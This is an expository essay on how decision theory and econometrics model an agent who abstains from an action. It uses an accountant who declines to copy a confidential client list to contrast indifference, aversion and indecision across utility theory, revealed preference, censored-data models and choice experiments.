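# Having no motive to act and having a motive not to act: how decision theory models forbidden actions

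## Zero, negative values and the comparison with not acting

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs and values combine, or ought to combine, into a decision. Philosophers, economists and statisticians all work on it. An agent is anything able to deliberate and act, and in most examples it is a person. One problem in the field is how to describe an action that someone could take but never does, such as lying under oath or reading a colleague's mail.

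A person may have no motive to act, because she is indifferent to the action, or she may have a motive not to act, because she ranks the action below not acting. Decision theorists usually write such attitudes as numbers, and the obvious notation gives the action a value of zero in the first case and a negative value in the second. This notation requires a point of comparison, because on the standard way of measuring value, zero has no meaning without one.

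An accountant could copy her firm's confidential client list, but she doesn't. She is abstaining, which means not taking an available action.

### Preference and utility

To prefer one option to another is to judge it more desirable, or more worth choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) separates this comparative attitude from concepts such as "good" or "desired", which apply to one item on its own. Some economists define preference as a pattern of choice, without reference to judgement. According to the same encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists take preference to be a judgement that explains choice.

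The formal theory starts from weak preference, which holds when an agent considers A at least as good as B. She strictly prefers A to B when she considers A at least as good as B but does not consider B at least as good as A. She is indifferent when she considers each at least as good as the other, and undecided when she considers neither at least as good as the other. Unlike an indifferent agent, an undecided agent has not judged the options equally good. Many textbook results assume completeness, which rules out indecision. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, denies that rationality requires completeness, because people often cannot reach a judgement or do not need one, and sometimes they would be wrong to reach one just before decisive information arrives.

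A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for options the agent likes better. Suppose the accountant likes a day off best, leaving the list alone and getting on with her work second, and copying the list least. The numbers 5, 0 and −10 represent that order, and so do 3, 2 and 1. An ordinal utility function represents only the order, so the distances between its numbers have no meaning.

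In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used lotteries to give the distances a meaning, as the philosopher Frank Ramsey had suggested in 1926. In the accountant's case, the lottery has two prizes, the day off and copying the list, and we vary the chances until she is indifferent between the lottery and leaving the list alone. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its prizes, each multiplied by its probability. If she is indifferent when the day off has a chance of 2/3 and copying a chance of 1/3, the utility of leaving the list alone is two thirds of the way from the utility of copying it to the utility of the day off. Values of −10 for copying, 0 for leaving the list alone and 5 for the day off fit, because 2/3 × 5 + 1/3 × (−10) = 0.

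Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that expected utility can represent an agent's preferences among lotteries exactly when those preferences meet four conditions: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Transitivity means that an agent who considers C at least as good as B, and B at least as good as A, must consider C at least as good as A. Continuity means that if one outcome is better than a second and worse than a third, some lottery over the second and third is exactly as good as the first. Independence means that a component shared by two lotteries does not affect which one the agent prefers.

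Now add 12 to every number.

| Option | Original scale | With 12 added |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the list | 0 | 12 |
| Copy the list | −10 | 2 |
| Take a day off | 5 | 17 |
| Toss a coin between copying and a day off | −2.5 | 9.5 |

The accountant's choices will not change. She still ranks the day off first and copying last. She still prefers leaving the list to the coin toss, by the same margin of 2.5, and is still indifferent between leaving the list and the lottery with chances of 2/3 and 1/3, since 2/3 × 17 + 1/3 × 2 = 12. In general, if u represents her preferences over lotteries, the functions that also represent them are exactly those of the form u′ = a·u + b, where a is positive. The constant b moves the zero and a changes the size of the unit, as in a conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

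On the second scale, copying the list has a value of 2 instead of −10, although the accountant's attitude to copying has not changed. The sign alone therefore doesn't show whether she is for or against it. The order of the options and the ratios between the gaps are the same on both scales, so copying still lies twice as far below leaving the list as the day off lies above it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory, an option has no absolute utility, at least without further assumptions.

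### Comparison with abstaining

The missing assumption is a benchmark for judging the action, and the ordinary idea of an option already contains one. For Bradley, an agent faces a genuine decision only if she has options, which are actions she can either perform or forgo. Every action therefore has an alternative, which is not doing it. Subtracting the value of leaving the list alone from the value of copying gives −10 − 0 = −10 on the first scale and 2 − 12 = −10 on the second. The 12 cancels, as any constant would. Multiplying the scale by a positive number would change the size of the difference but not its sign. So on any of these scales, a negative value relative to abstaining means that the agent ranks the action below not taking it, which is aversion. A value of zero means that she ranks the two equally, which is indifference.

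Broome (1993), in *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, defends the general claim behind this manoeuvre. Some properties, such as width, have a true zero. To say that an electron has no width is to say more than that nothing is narrower. Broome argues that goodness has no such zero. When people call something good, they compare it with an obvious standard, which for an action or event is usually what would have happened otherwise. In Broome's example, someone who says it was a good thing that a friend brought the corkscrew to a picnic means only that the picnic would have been worse without one. If Broome is right, someone who knew which was better in every pair of things would know everything about which things are good.

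The benchmark can change, though, even when the action stays the same. If the accountant's manager threatens to dock £15 from her pay unless she copies the list, abstaining becomes a worse prospect, and an accountant who was mildly averse to copying may now prefer it to abstaining. She may still find the act just as distasteful as before. Whether an action's value is positive or negative therefore depends on the particular alternative it is compared with, which for the accountant, without the threat, is an ordinary afternoon's work.

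Philosophers compared acting with not acting, and more generally a thing's happening with its not happening, well before modern utility theory. In *The Fundamental Value Universal* (1919), Brogan tried to define every term of value using only the relation "better". He defined a thing as good, or as having positive value, if its existence is better than its non-existence, and as bad, or as having negative value, if its non-existence is better than its existence. He distinguished two uses of "indifferent". A thing may be better or worse than something else but neither better nor worse than its own absence, which gives it a neutral place on the scale of value. Or it may be neither better nor worse than anything, and so have no place on the scale at all. An accountant who has weighed copying the list and found it neither better nor worse than leaving it resembles the first case, while one who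 never includes copying among the options to compare is closer to the second.

Logicians later recast Brogan's comparison in terms of propositions. Let p stand for "the accountant copies the list" and not-p for its negation. Then p is good if it is better than not-p, bad if not-p is better than p, and neutral if the two are equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) describes how Sören Halldén and Georg Henrik von Wright built such comparisons into formal systems. In von Wright's system it is a logical truth that every good proposition is better than every bad one. A more contentious result, in Halldén's logic, is that no neutral proposition can be better than another. The proof uses the principle of contraposition, which Halldén adopted and which says that if p is better than q, then not-q is better than not-p. Suppose that p and q are both neutral and that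 p is better than q. By contraposition, not-q is better than not-p. But not-q is as good as q, and not-p is as good as p, so q is better than p, which contradicts the supposition. Anyone who doubts contraposition will think that the logic should have left open whether one neutral proposition can be better than another.

A simpler difficulty with defining a good thing as one that is better than its negation is that every disaster that failed to occur then counts as good, which seems odd. The absence of a fire in the office last night, for example, is better than a fire. Brogan avoided this by holding that negative facts are always neutral. In 1966, Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa instead changed the definition. They took as their neutral standard the states of affairs that are neither better nor worse than their negations, and called a thing good if it is better than some state of that kind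 and bad if it is worse. A night without a fire can then be equal in value to the neutral standard. In 1990, Sven Ove Hansson kept the comparison with negation but required that a good thing, and everything at least as good as it, each be better than its own negation. This guarantees that anything better than a good thing is also good.

Some philosophers object to defining "good" in terms of "better". Gustafsson (2016), in *Still Not ‘Good’ in Terms of ‘Better’*, replies to newer definitions by Erik Carlson and objects that the earlier ones rule out some reasonable theories of value by fiat. Rønnow-Rasmussen (2023), in *Detaching Betterness From Value*, offers examples meant to show that one thing can be better than another without being good in any sense. These objections matter for defining goodness, but they matter much less for a claim about the accountant's aversion, which concerns how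 she ranks an action against its omission and leaves open whether either is good or bad.

### Jeffrey's zero

Richard Jeffrey, whose theory of decision dates from 1965, found a zero that does not require anyone to single out an act of abstaining. In his theory an action is a proposition like any other, one that the agent happens to be able to make true. The desirability of a proposition, written des, is an average over the different ways in which it could be true, and the weight on each way is its probability given that the proposition is true. Apply this to a tautology, a proposition that is true whatever happens, such as "either she copies the list or she does not". It can be true in two ways, so its desirability is P(p)des(p) + P(not-p)des(not-p). As Broome reports, Jeffrey's zero is the value of the tautology. That gives

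P(p)des(p) + P(not-p)des(not-p) = 0.

Suppose the accountant gives a probability of 0.2 to her copying the list (p), and that copying has a desirability of −8. Then 0.2 × (−8) + 0.8 × des(not-p) = 0, so des(not-p) = 1.6 / 0.8 = 2. We can read the zero as the value of no news, since she learns nothing from hearing a tautology. Hearing that she will copy the list would be bad news, and hearing that she won't would be mildly good news, because she had some doubt about it. The tautology's value is an average of the values of p and not-p, so it lies between them, and comparing p with zero gives the same sign as comparing p with not-p.

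The gap between −8 and 2 is again 10, so this accountant's aversion is as strong as before. On Jeffrey's scale, the act has a negative value and the omission a positive one, and their sizes depend on how likely she thinks the act is. With a probability of one half, the values would be −5 and 5. With a probability of 0.01, they would be −9.9 and 0.1, so the more confident she is that she will abstain, the lower the news value of abstaining. If she is certain that she will not copy the list, the desirability of copying is undefined, since Jeffrey ranks only propositions that the agent considers possible. In the semantics Nicholas Rescher gave for preference logic in the 1960s, the value of not-p is minus the value of p, so the values would be −5 and 5 whatever the probabilities. With Brogan's neutral omissions, the act would have a value of −10 and the omission a value of 0.

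The size of the figure −8 also has limited meaning. Ethan Bolker, who proved the main theorem for Jeffrey's theory, showed when preferences fit a probability function and a desirability function together, but the same preferences may fit more than one such pair. The figure's sign is more reliable than its size because it depends only on whether the agent ranks copying above or below the tautology.

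### Five accountants

The simplest convention for comparing agents who all abstain is to give leaving the list a value of 0 and each pound a value of 1. If copying has a value of −10, it is as bad for that accountant as losing £10. This is a simplification, because people may not value each pound equally, or may dislike risk. Either could explain why someone prefers £50 for certain to an even chance of £100, and Bradley notes that expected utility mixes the two together. Measuring in pounds also does not make different people's feelings comparable. Two accountants may both put copying at −10 while one is far more troubled by it, or far less attached to money.

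Suppose five accountants are each alone with the list and can either copy it or leave it. They all have the same menu, which is the set of options open to an agent on one occasion. All five leave the list alone.

| Accountant | How copying compares with leaving the list | Value of copying |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Exactly level | 0 |
| Averse | Below | −10 |
| Undecided | No ranking either way | No single number |
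| Excluding | She removes copying from the menu before she compares anything | None |
| Lexical | Below, whatever gain comes with it | No finite number |

The averse accountant is the easiest to explain. She compares 0 with −10 and takes the larger.

The indifferent accountant assigns 0 both to copying the list and to not copying it, so she has no motive to do either. The theory permits both options because they are tied for best. Something outside her ranking broke the tie, perhaps habit or the distance to the photocopier. If the tie had been broken the other way, she would have copied the list with exactly the same preferences.

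The undecided accountant has no tie to break, because she has not judged the two options equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences distinguishes several reasons why a preference may be missing. She may not have thought about the choice, and would find a settled preference if she did. Reflection might lead her to more than one possible preference. Or she may be unable to compare a client's privacy with her own advantage, in which case thinking longer will not help. Bradley represents an agent like her with a set of utility functions. Copying might have a value of −4 in some of them and 6 in others, and she has a preference only where every function in the set agrees on the ranking. Since she does not prefer either option, she too is permitted to choose either.

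The excluding accountant applies a rule before comparing any options. The rule removes copying, so her permitted set (the options that remain) contains only leaving the list, and she needs no values to choose it. The lexical accountant compares both options, but gives lexical priority to leaving the list. Lexical priority means that one consideration outranks any amount of another, as the first letter of a word outranks all the later ones in dictionary order. No finite penalty in pounds can therefore represent how she ranks copying.

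A witness who saw only the refusal could not tell which of the five was at the desk. The witness also could not tell an averse accountant at −10 from one at −1 or −10,000, since all three leave the list alone when they have nothing to gain by copying it. To tell the five apart, the witness would need to know what each would do or think in other circumstances.

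## The view that a refusal shows only a ranking

The witness can conclude from the one refusal that the accountant did not prefer copying the list to leaving it alone. If her preferences can be measured in pounds, and v is the value of copying relative to abstaining, then v ≤ 0. Some economists think that a science of choice should stop there. On their view, "she has no motive to copy" and "she has a motive not to copy" do not describe two different facts about the accountant, because her choice shows only that she did not rank copying above abstaining.

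The best argument for this view starts from the fact that the zero of the utility scale is conventional, so the number attached to copying means nothing on its own. Anyone who thinks the averse accountant has something the indifferent one lacks must therefore explain it by a comparison. They will probably say that the averse accountant would refuse £5 to copy the list, while the indifferent one would accept. But that is a choice between different options, copying the list for £5 and leaving it and getting nothing. In the choice they actually faced, both accountants left the list, and a theory can predict this without any difference between them. An economist who argues this way can grant that the two may feel quite differently about copying the list, and leave their feelings to psychology.

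### Samuelson's revealed preference

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson tried to build the theory of the consumer on purchases alone. Economists had already stopped treating utility as a measurable quantity, but they still described consumers by their indifference between combinations of goods. Samuelson objected that if nobody can learn how utility behaves by introspection, many people will doubt that anyone can learn about indifference that way. He found "vestigial traces of the utility concept" even in the most modern work of his day.

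His replacement was a rule about shopping. Suppose that bread costs £1 and cheese £3, and a shopper spends £12 on six loaves and two cheeses. Three loaves and three cheeses would also have cost £12, so she could have bought them and didn't. Her purchase reveals a preference for the first batch. Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference says that she will not then select the second batch over the first. If bread and cheese both cost £2 the next week and she buys the second batch for £12, she has not broken the axiom, because the first batch would now cost £16. If bread costs £1 and cheese £4, the second batch costs £15 and the first only £14. Buying the second would then break the axiom, since she could have had the first. In symbols, where x⁰ and x¹ are different batches bought at prices p⁰ and p¹,

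if p⁰·x¹ ≤ p⁰·x⁰, then p¹·x⁰ > p¹·x¹.

The same idea applies to any menu. In *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, Border (2012) cautiously states that if someone chooses x when she could have chosen y, we may infer that she prefers x to y or is indifferent between them. Whether a record of choices can show indifference depends on what it can contain. If c(A), an agent's choice from menu A, can contain several options, then c({copy, leave}) = {copy, leave} records that the accountant is indifferent between the two.

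Suppose the record contains exactly one chosen option per menu. The accountant's entry is c({copy, leave}) = {leave}, which records that copying was available and that she rejected it. For the two to appear tied, she would also have to choose copying from another menu that contained both, perhaps with a day off as a third option. The weak axiom rules out that pair of choices, so the economist would class her as inconsistent. As long as her choices obey the axiom, no two options from the same menu can appear tied. An indifferent accountant will therefore appear to have a strict preference if she always happens to break ties the same way, and will appear inconsistent if she doesn't.

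Border sees no easy way round this outside the laboratory. An experimenter can ask people to cross out the options they reject and can treat whatever remains as chosen, but a till receipt or a ballot paper doesn't show whether someone would have accepted another option just as readily. Repeated choices don't settle the matter. Someone who has a burrito on Monday, pasta on Tuesday and sushi on Wednesday may be indifferent among the three, or she may like variety and have followed a single plan for the week.

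The theory is powerful within this limit. If an agent chooses something from every menu of two or three options and obeys the weak axiom, a complete and transitive ranking reproduces her choices. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) describes two related results. In 1950, Hendrik Houthakker showed that further restrictions on choice recover everything the older theory of ordinal utility implied about demand. In 1967, Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite set of choices. The resulting ranking is an as-if preference, meaning it reproduces the agent's choices whether or not she holds it. When the record has one entry per menu, the ranking has no ties. For all five accountants, the procedure ranks leaving the list strictly above copying it.

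Beck separates the research programme from two philosophical claims often associated with it. One is that economists should admit no evidence except choices. The other is that a preference, in economics, is nothing more than a pattern of choice. Most philosophers of economics reject the second claim, for two reasons. Economists often explain choices by preferences, but a preference that consisted in choosing could not also cause the choice. And nobody can infer a preference from a choice without knowing what the chooser believed. In Beck's example, which he takes from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado cream. Similarly, if an accountant did not copy the list because she mistook it for last year's, nobody could infer from her refusal how she ranks copying the current one.

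Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) concedes that economists need some access to beliefs to describe the options correctly, but argues that preferences over those options can still be patterns of choice. Hausman's *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023) maintains, against her and other critics, that the theory is "completely untenable". Even if Thoma is right, indifference and aversion still differ, because the patterns include what an agent would choose in circumstances that never arise, and the averse accountant would refuse some offers that the indifferent one would take. Denying the difference altogether requires excluding hypothetical choices and counting only what people actually do.

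### Rothbard's claim and the replies to it

Murray Rothbard belonged to the Austrian school, a tradition in economics that goes back to Carl Menger. He followed Ludwig von Mises in trying to deduce economic theory solely from the fact that people act for purposes. In *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* (1956), he argued that a person's actual choice demonstrates that she preferred what she chose at the moment of choosing, a principle he called demonstrated preference. He faulted Samuelson for combining choices made at different times, which requires assuming that a shopper's preferences stay the same from one week to the next. Rothbard saw no justification for that assumption. He also rejected questionnaires, because people value things differently when they talk about them and may not tell the truth.

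Rothbard concluded that "indifference can never be demonstrated by action," arguing that every action is a choice and every choice signifies a definite preference. Someone who really did not care whether she used 5.1 or 5.2 ounces of butter would never have to choose between them. The traditional counterexample is Buridan's ass, which stands between two equally attractive bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to pick either. Rothbard replied that the animal has a third option, starvation, which it ranks below both bales. If it must have one of the bales, it can choose by flipping a coin, and he wrote that the flip then establishes a preference. Two economists, Charles Kennedy and Vivian Walsh, had suggested that a person reveals indifference by choosing each of two things half the time. Rothbard again answered that her preferences might have changed between choices.

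On this view, none of the five accountants was indifferent. All five left the list alone, so all five preferred to do so, including the one who would have copied it had the photocopier been nearer. Rothbard openly accepted this kind of result, writing that it is immaterial to economics whether a man takes A because he strongly prefers it or because he tossed a coin. But that remark weakens the claim, because if a coin toss is enough for a "definite preference", the phrase means only that one option was taken and the other was not, which is compatible with what everyone else means by indifference.

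*Choice and Indifference* (2010), one of the more careful replies, came from Rothbard's own school. It uses a case that Austrian economists had already argued over, in which a mother sees her two sons, Peter and Paul, drowning and has time to save only one. She loves them equally and would much rather lose one than both. She saves Peter. Her preference for losing one son over losing both explains why she acted, even if she did not prefer Peter to Paul. More generally, whenever two actions tie for best and exclude each other, the agent must take one and forgo the other. This is also true when every available action ties. A prisoner shackled to a wall who doesn't care whether he rocks from side to side will still either rock or not.

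The paper considers two ways of saving the strict view. Both respond to an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick, who pointed out that Austrian economists need indifference themselves, since they count pounds of butter as interchangeable units of one commodity. Walter Block replied that the pounds are interchangeable until their owner has to give one up, at which point she ranks that pound below the rest. *Choice and Indifference* objects that this makes the choice produce the preference, when preferences were supposed to explain choices, and that nothing about the butter has changed. Hans-Hermann Hoppe replied instead that the mother chose to rescue a child, and that which child she rescued is not part of the description of her choice. Applied to the accountant, this would mean that an indifferent person chose only to get on with her afternoon and never chose against copying the list.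 Hoppe's account has to say this both of someone who gave the list no thought, where it may be true, and of someone who considered copying it, found no reason for or against it, and then left it, where it is much less plausible.

*Choice and Indifference* proposes replacing revealed preference with a law of revealed non-preference. An action shows that the agent did not strictly prefer any of the alternatives she believed she had. She may have ranked them below the option she chose or level with it. The paper also holds that no single action shows indifference, because nobody can choose each of two incompatible options over the other at the same time. We have to infer indifference from what the person would have done in other circumstances.

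Caplan (1999), writing from outside the Austrian school, makes the same logical point in *The Austrian Search for Realistic Foundations* and adds an objection about evidence. Someone may see him choose a green sweater, but he knows that he would not have minded letting a coin pick the blue one. Mises and Rothbard could hardly dismiss such knowledge, because they mocked the behaviourist who watches a railway station at rush hour and records only people running back and forth. Caplan also gives the example of wanting ice cream at this instant. He could never reveal that want in action, because the instant will have passed before he finds a vendor. Some Austrians still disagree, including García (2023), who maintains in *A Brief Note on Indifference* that indifference between ends cannot exist. But the critics have the stronger argument about the accountant. To get from "she left the list" to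 "she preferred leaving it", Rothbard needs the premise that ties are impossible, and his only support for that premise is that no action displays one.

### Buying none

The same inequality appears in demand theory. A buyer takes none of a good whenever the first unit is worth less to her than its price, however large or small the difference. Suppose three people value a first unit at £3, £0 and −£4. The third would rather not have it even for free, but at any price above £3, none of the three buys it.

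| Value of first unit | Price £5 | Price £2 | Free | Paid £5 to take it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £3 | None | Buys | Takes it | Takes it |
| £0 | None | None | Level | Takes it |
| −£4 | None | None | Declines | Takes it |

At £5 none of the three people buys anything, so the shop records a zero for each. Each zero means that the first unit was worth no more than £5 to that person. At £2 only the first person buys. If the good is free, the second is indifferent between taking one and not. The third will accept one only if someone pays her more than £4, so £4 is the boundary of her compensation price, the smallest payment for which an agent would take an action she otherwise wouldn't.

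Prices are seldom negative. If they are always positive, the second and third buyers will never buy, and we can't tell them apart from any amount of sales data. Border gives a mathematical example with the same consequence. Suppose someone always prefers more tea, and prefers more biscuits only when the amounts of tea are equal. No utility function can represent her ranking. But since tea and biscuits both cost money, she spends everything on tea. So does someone with no interest in biscuits, and so does someone who breaks ties in favour of fewer biscuits. All three have identical demand at every positive price and every income, so an economist with unlimited observations of purchases at positive prices still couldn't know whether a customer's attitude to biscuits was positive, neutral or negative.

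### How statisticians model zeros

Surveys of spending are full of zeros, because most households do not buy a car or a fridge in any given year. In 1958 James Tobin proposed a way to use them that takes the inequality literally. His model gives each household an underlying demand y*, which depends on things like income plus a random term and can fall below zero. Actual spending y equals y* when y* is positive, and equals zero otherwise:

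y = max(0, y*).

Statisticians call such data censored, because every negative value of y* appears as zero. To fit the model, they calculate how probable the observed amount was for each positive purchase, and how probable it was that y* would be zero or less for each zero. If the model predicts a y* of −£200 for some household, and the random term is normal with a standard deviation of £400, the household has a 69 per cent chance of buying nothing. The −£200 comes from extending the pattern among buyers below zero, where no one can observe it, so it measures how far the household is from buying a fridge, not how much it dislikes fridges.

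In Tobin's model, anything that makes a purchase more likely also makes the expected amount larger. This is often wrong. Older people might be less likely than younger people to buy a motorcycle but spend more when they do. John Cragg's 1971 hurdle model therefore uses one equation for whether a household buys (the hurdle) and another for how much it spends if it does. Criminologists have since used the model to study offending. In its simplest version, every zero belongs to someone who did not clear the hurdle, and the model does not specify why.

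Zero-inflated models try to divide the zeros themselves. They assume that the population contains people who would never buy and potential buyers who may happen to buy none. If π is the share who never would, and f(0) is the chance that a potential buyer takes none, then

P(none) = π + (1 − π)f(0).

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 adults bought no cigarettes last week, and the other 200 bought an average of 1.58 packs. If the weekly purchases of potential smokers follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, that average among buyers corresponds to an average of one pack among all potential smokers. About 37 per cent of potential smokers would then buy none in a given week, and the 200 buyers would be the other 63 per cent. That makes about 316 potential smokers, of whom 116 bought none. The other 684 people who bought none would never smoke.

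The division depends heavily on the assumed distribution. A geometric distribution, in which each additional pack is less likely than the last by a constant factor, can give the same average of 1.58 packs among buyers, but with about 457 people who would never smoke. The predictions for buyers differ only modestly, with 116 people buying exactly one pack under the earlier distribution and 126 under the geometric. Price differences between towns or years can help separate the two groups, because potential smokers should respond to them and people who would never smoke should not.

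In 2007, Mark Harris and Xueyan Zhao applied a model of this family to Australian survey data on smoking. Their version first separates participants in the tobacco market from non-participants, then places the participants on an ordered scale of consumption that starts at zero. They concluded that policy recommendations could mislead if they ignored the first step. For example, a tax increase may keep someone who has gone a month without cigarettes from starting again, but it won't change the behavior of someone who would not smoke at any price.

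These models show that zeros in a population need not all have the same cause, which counts against the view that choice data can never reveal the reason for a refusal. But the models separate potential smokers from people who would never smoke, rather than indifference from aversion. Of the three buyers in the table, the first is a potential customer put off by the price. The other two, one who finds cigarettes disgusting and one who is indifferent to them and so never pays for any, both fall among those who would never smoke. For any single person with a zero, the model gives only a probability of belonging to each group.

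Another kind of zero appears in surveys that ask people what they would pay for something without a market price, such as the protection of a wetland. Some respondents answer £0 because the wetland is worth nothing to them. Others value it but object to the question, perhaps because they think the government or a polluter should pay. Economists call the second answer a protest zero, and they usually look for it by asking people who said £0 why they did. If 50 out of 100 respondents offer £20 each, another 30 have no interest in the wetland and 20 are protesting, the average is £10 with the protests counted as zeros and £12.50 with them left out. Neither figure includes what the protesters think the wetland is worth. Someone who wants it drained because of the mosquitoes will also answer £0 if the form does not accept negative numbers.

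### Records with more than one choice

The follow-up question in such surveys relies on what people say, which Rothbard would not have allowed. But experimenters can also learn more than a single zero shows from choices alone, by changing what they let people choose. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) showed each subject 50 menus of two, three or four options and let them pick as many options from each as they liked. The options were six pairs of gift cards, each pair worth £20. At the end, the experimenter drew one menu at random and paid out on it. A subject who had picked everything on that menu received a random item from it, so anyone with a favourite had a reason not to pick everything. A subject who had picked only some of the options made a final choice, and lost part of a cash payment if that choice was outside her earlier selection.

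Gerasimou excluded three people who always picked everything and analysed the other 138. He counted 100 of them as close to maximising a utility function, because removing at most 15 of each person's 50 choices made the rest fit one perfectly. Of these 100, 83 per cent had at least one tie between different options in their best-fitting ranking, and the average was more than three ties. Subjects had little incentive to report ties, since an indifferent person loses nothing by naming only one option. Some people may also have picked everything because they were undecided rather than indifferent. Even so, the experiment recorded choices of the form c(A) = {x, y}, which would be impossible if subjects had to choose exactly one option from each menu.

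Repeated choices offer another way to detect indifference. In *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) gave 308 people in Britain and Germany the same 15 menus of money lotteries five times each, without feedback, and let them avoid choosing at a small expected cost. About a quarter chose consistently with some ranking in all 75 decisions, and about half of those revealed at least one indifference. Rothbard rejected this kind of evidence in advance, and the worry about it is serious. In 1959 Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak warned that an analyst who reads every reversal as indifference will probably find indifference everywhere. Dohmen and Gerasimou guard against this by requiring each person's ties to fit into a consistent ranking of all the lotteries, though nobody can prove that a subject's tastes stayed the same throughout a session.

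What an experimenter can learn thus depends on which menus she offers and which answers she accepts. *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments* (2026) treats the choice of menus as a design problem. Each observed choice rules out some preferences, and two preferences count as the same type in an experiment exactly when they lead to the same choices from every menu in it. If the accountant can either copy the list or leave it, and she refuses to copy it, the experimenter learns only that v ≤ 0. If the accountant also turned down £5 to copy it, the experimenter would learn that v ≤ −5, which rules out indifference.

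## The view that indifference, aversion and indecision can be told apart

Economists who think that choices can separate indifference from aversion rely on further observations, such as the accountant's refusal of £5. That refusal rules out indifference only if the accountant likes money and ranks the two options. An undecided accountant might also refuse the £5, so separating either attitude from indecision requires observing choices from more menus.

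### Savage's bonus test

The statistician Leonard Savage suggested the simplest test in 1954. Suppose someone chose A over B, and we want to know whether she preferred A or was indifferent. We add a small sum of money to B and offer the choice again. If she was indifferent, any bonus makes B the better option. If she strictly preferred A, a small enough bonus won't change her choice.

Let v be the value of copying the list relative to abstaining, and t the payment for copying it, both in pounds. The accountant copies the list if v + t is above zero. The indifferent accountant, with v = 0, will copy the list for a penny, and will also leave it alone for a penny. The averse accountant, with v = −10, refuses £9.99, because copying would still be worth −£0.01, and accepts £10.01. Her compensation price is £10, the payment at which she is indifferent between copying the list with the money and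 leaving it without. The test therefore measures the strength of her aversion as well as its direction.

Danan (2006), in *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*, turned Savage's remark into a theorem. He gives each agent two rankings. Her behavioural ranking records which of two options she would take, and her cognitive ranking records which she likes at least as much as the other. He assumes that she never takes an option she likes strictly less, and that her cognitive ranking covers every pair. The two rankings can then differ only where she is indifferent between two options and takes one anyway.

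He adds two assumptions to recover the cognitive ranking from behaviour. Continuity here means that if someone likes B less than A, she also likes everything sufficiently close to B less than A. Nonsatiation means that every option has a slightly better one close to it, such as the same option with a little more money. Under these assumptions, someone who took A over B was indifferent between them exactly when arbitrarily small changes to B would have made her take B instead.

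Danan's own example shows how much depends on the assumptions. Someone choosing between bundles of bread and cheese always takes the larger total, and takes the bundle with more bread when the totals are equal. She may care only about the total and use bread to break ties. She may prefer bread, but so weakly that any difference in the total outweighs it. Or she may be indifferent among all bundles. Her choices fit all three descriptions, but continuity rules out the weak preference for bread, and nonsatiation rules out the general indifference. Similarly, an accountant who copies the list for any payment, but always leaves it when the money is equal, may think copying slightly wrong. Savage's test would class her as indifferent, because it detects only attitudes that are worth some amount of money.

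A more familiar worry is that the bonus changes the option. Copying the list for £5 looks like taking a bribe, but copying it for nothing may not. Suppose the accountant puts copying at 0 and being paid for it at −6. She will refuse £5, and so will a colleague who puts copying itself at −6 and doesn't mind being paid. The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee found an effect of this kind in a Swiss survey in the 1990s. About half of the residents they asked would have accepted a nuclear waste site in their community, but only about a quarter would when offered compensation. Cases like the accountant's violate Danan's nonsatiation assumption that a little more money makes an option better, since the first penny lowers the value of copying from 0 to −5.99.

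An experimenter can partly check for this by offering the accountant £5 to copy something harmless, like the office telephone list. If she refuses that too, she probably objects to the payment. If she accepts, her refusal to copy the client list is related to confidentiality, although she might still object more to selling the list than to copying it. The experimenter could also avoid money and move the photocopier next to her desk. An indifferent accountant who hadn't copied the list because of the walk might now copy it, while an averse one would not unless avoiding the walk was worth £10 to her.

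So a compensation price may measure someone's attitude to the payment as well as to the act. But the objection doesn't support the view that indifference and aversion are the same, because it assumes that there is a fact about how the accountant ranks unpaid copying, which the test can measure incorrectly.

### Repeated choices with noise

If the accountant faces the same choice every afternoon and chooses with some randomness, an observer may not need a bonus. A common model of random choice is the logit rule,

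P(copy) = 1 / (1 + e^(−v/λ)),

where λ is the amount of noise. With very little noise she nearly always takes the better option, and with a great deal her choices are close to a coin toss. Set λ to 2. For the indifferent accountant, v/λ is 0, so she copies with probability 1 / (1 + 1), or 50 per cent. For the averse accountant, v/λ is −5, which gives 1 / (1 + e⁵) = 1 / 149.4, or about 0.7 per cent. In 200 afternoons, we would expect the indifferent accountant to copy the list about 100 times and the averse one once or twice.

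One refusal is weak evidence of aversion, because the indifferent accountant refuses half the time. Seven refusals in a row are much stronger evidence, because the averse accountant refuses all seven times about 95 per cent of the time, and the indifferent one less than 1 per cent.

However, the frequencies identify only the ratio of v to λ. An accountant with v = −1 and λ = 0.2 also copies 0.7 per cent of the time, though her compensation price is £1 instead of £10. The calculation also assumes that an indifferent person's choices vary. Danan points out that she need not randomise, since in her own view always picking the same option does no harm.

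Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, ask when we can attribute random choices to ties. On their definition, indifference induces a pattern of choice if some complete and transitive ranking puts exactly the options the agent sometimes takes at the top of each menu. Someone who takes x over y 99 per cent of the time meets this definition, with x and y tied. But Ok and Tserenjigmid think it more plausible that she prefers x, and takes y by mistake or in an unusual mood. Under the logit rule with noise of 2, a 99 to 1 split corresponds to a gap of about £9.20 (2 × ln 99) between x and y. Since the logit rule gives every option some chance, even the accountant who copies 0.7 per cent of the time meets the definition of indifference. They therefore treat the definition as a necessary condition, which can rule out ties as the only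 source of a pattern but cannot establish that ties produced it.

### Indecision and small improvements

Even an equal split need not come from indifference, because the undecided accountant may also copy on some days and not on others. Some of her utility functions put the value of copying at −4 and others at 6. If someone offers her £3 to copy the list, these values become −1 and 9. If the £3 is for leaving it, the values of copying relative to leaving it become −7 and 3. With either offer, one value is still negative and the other positive, so her utility functions still differ on whether copying is better.

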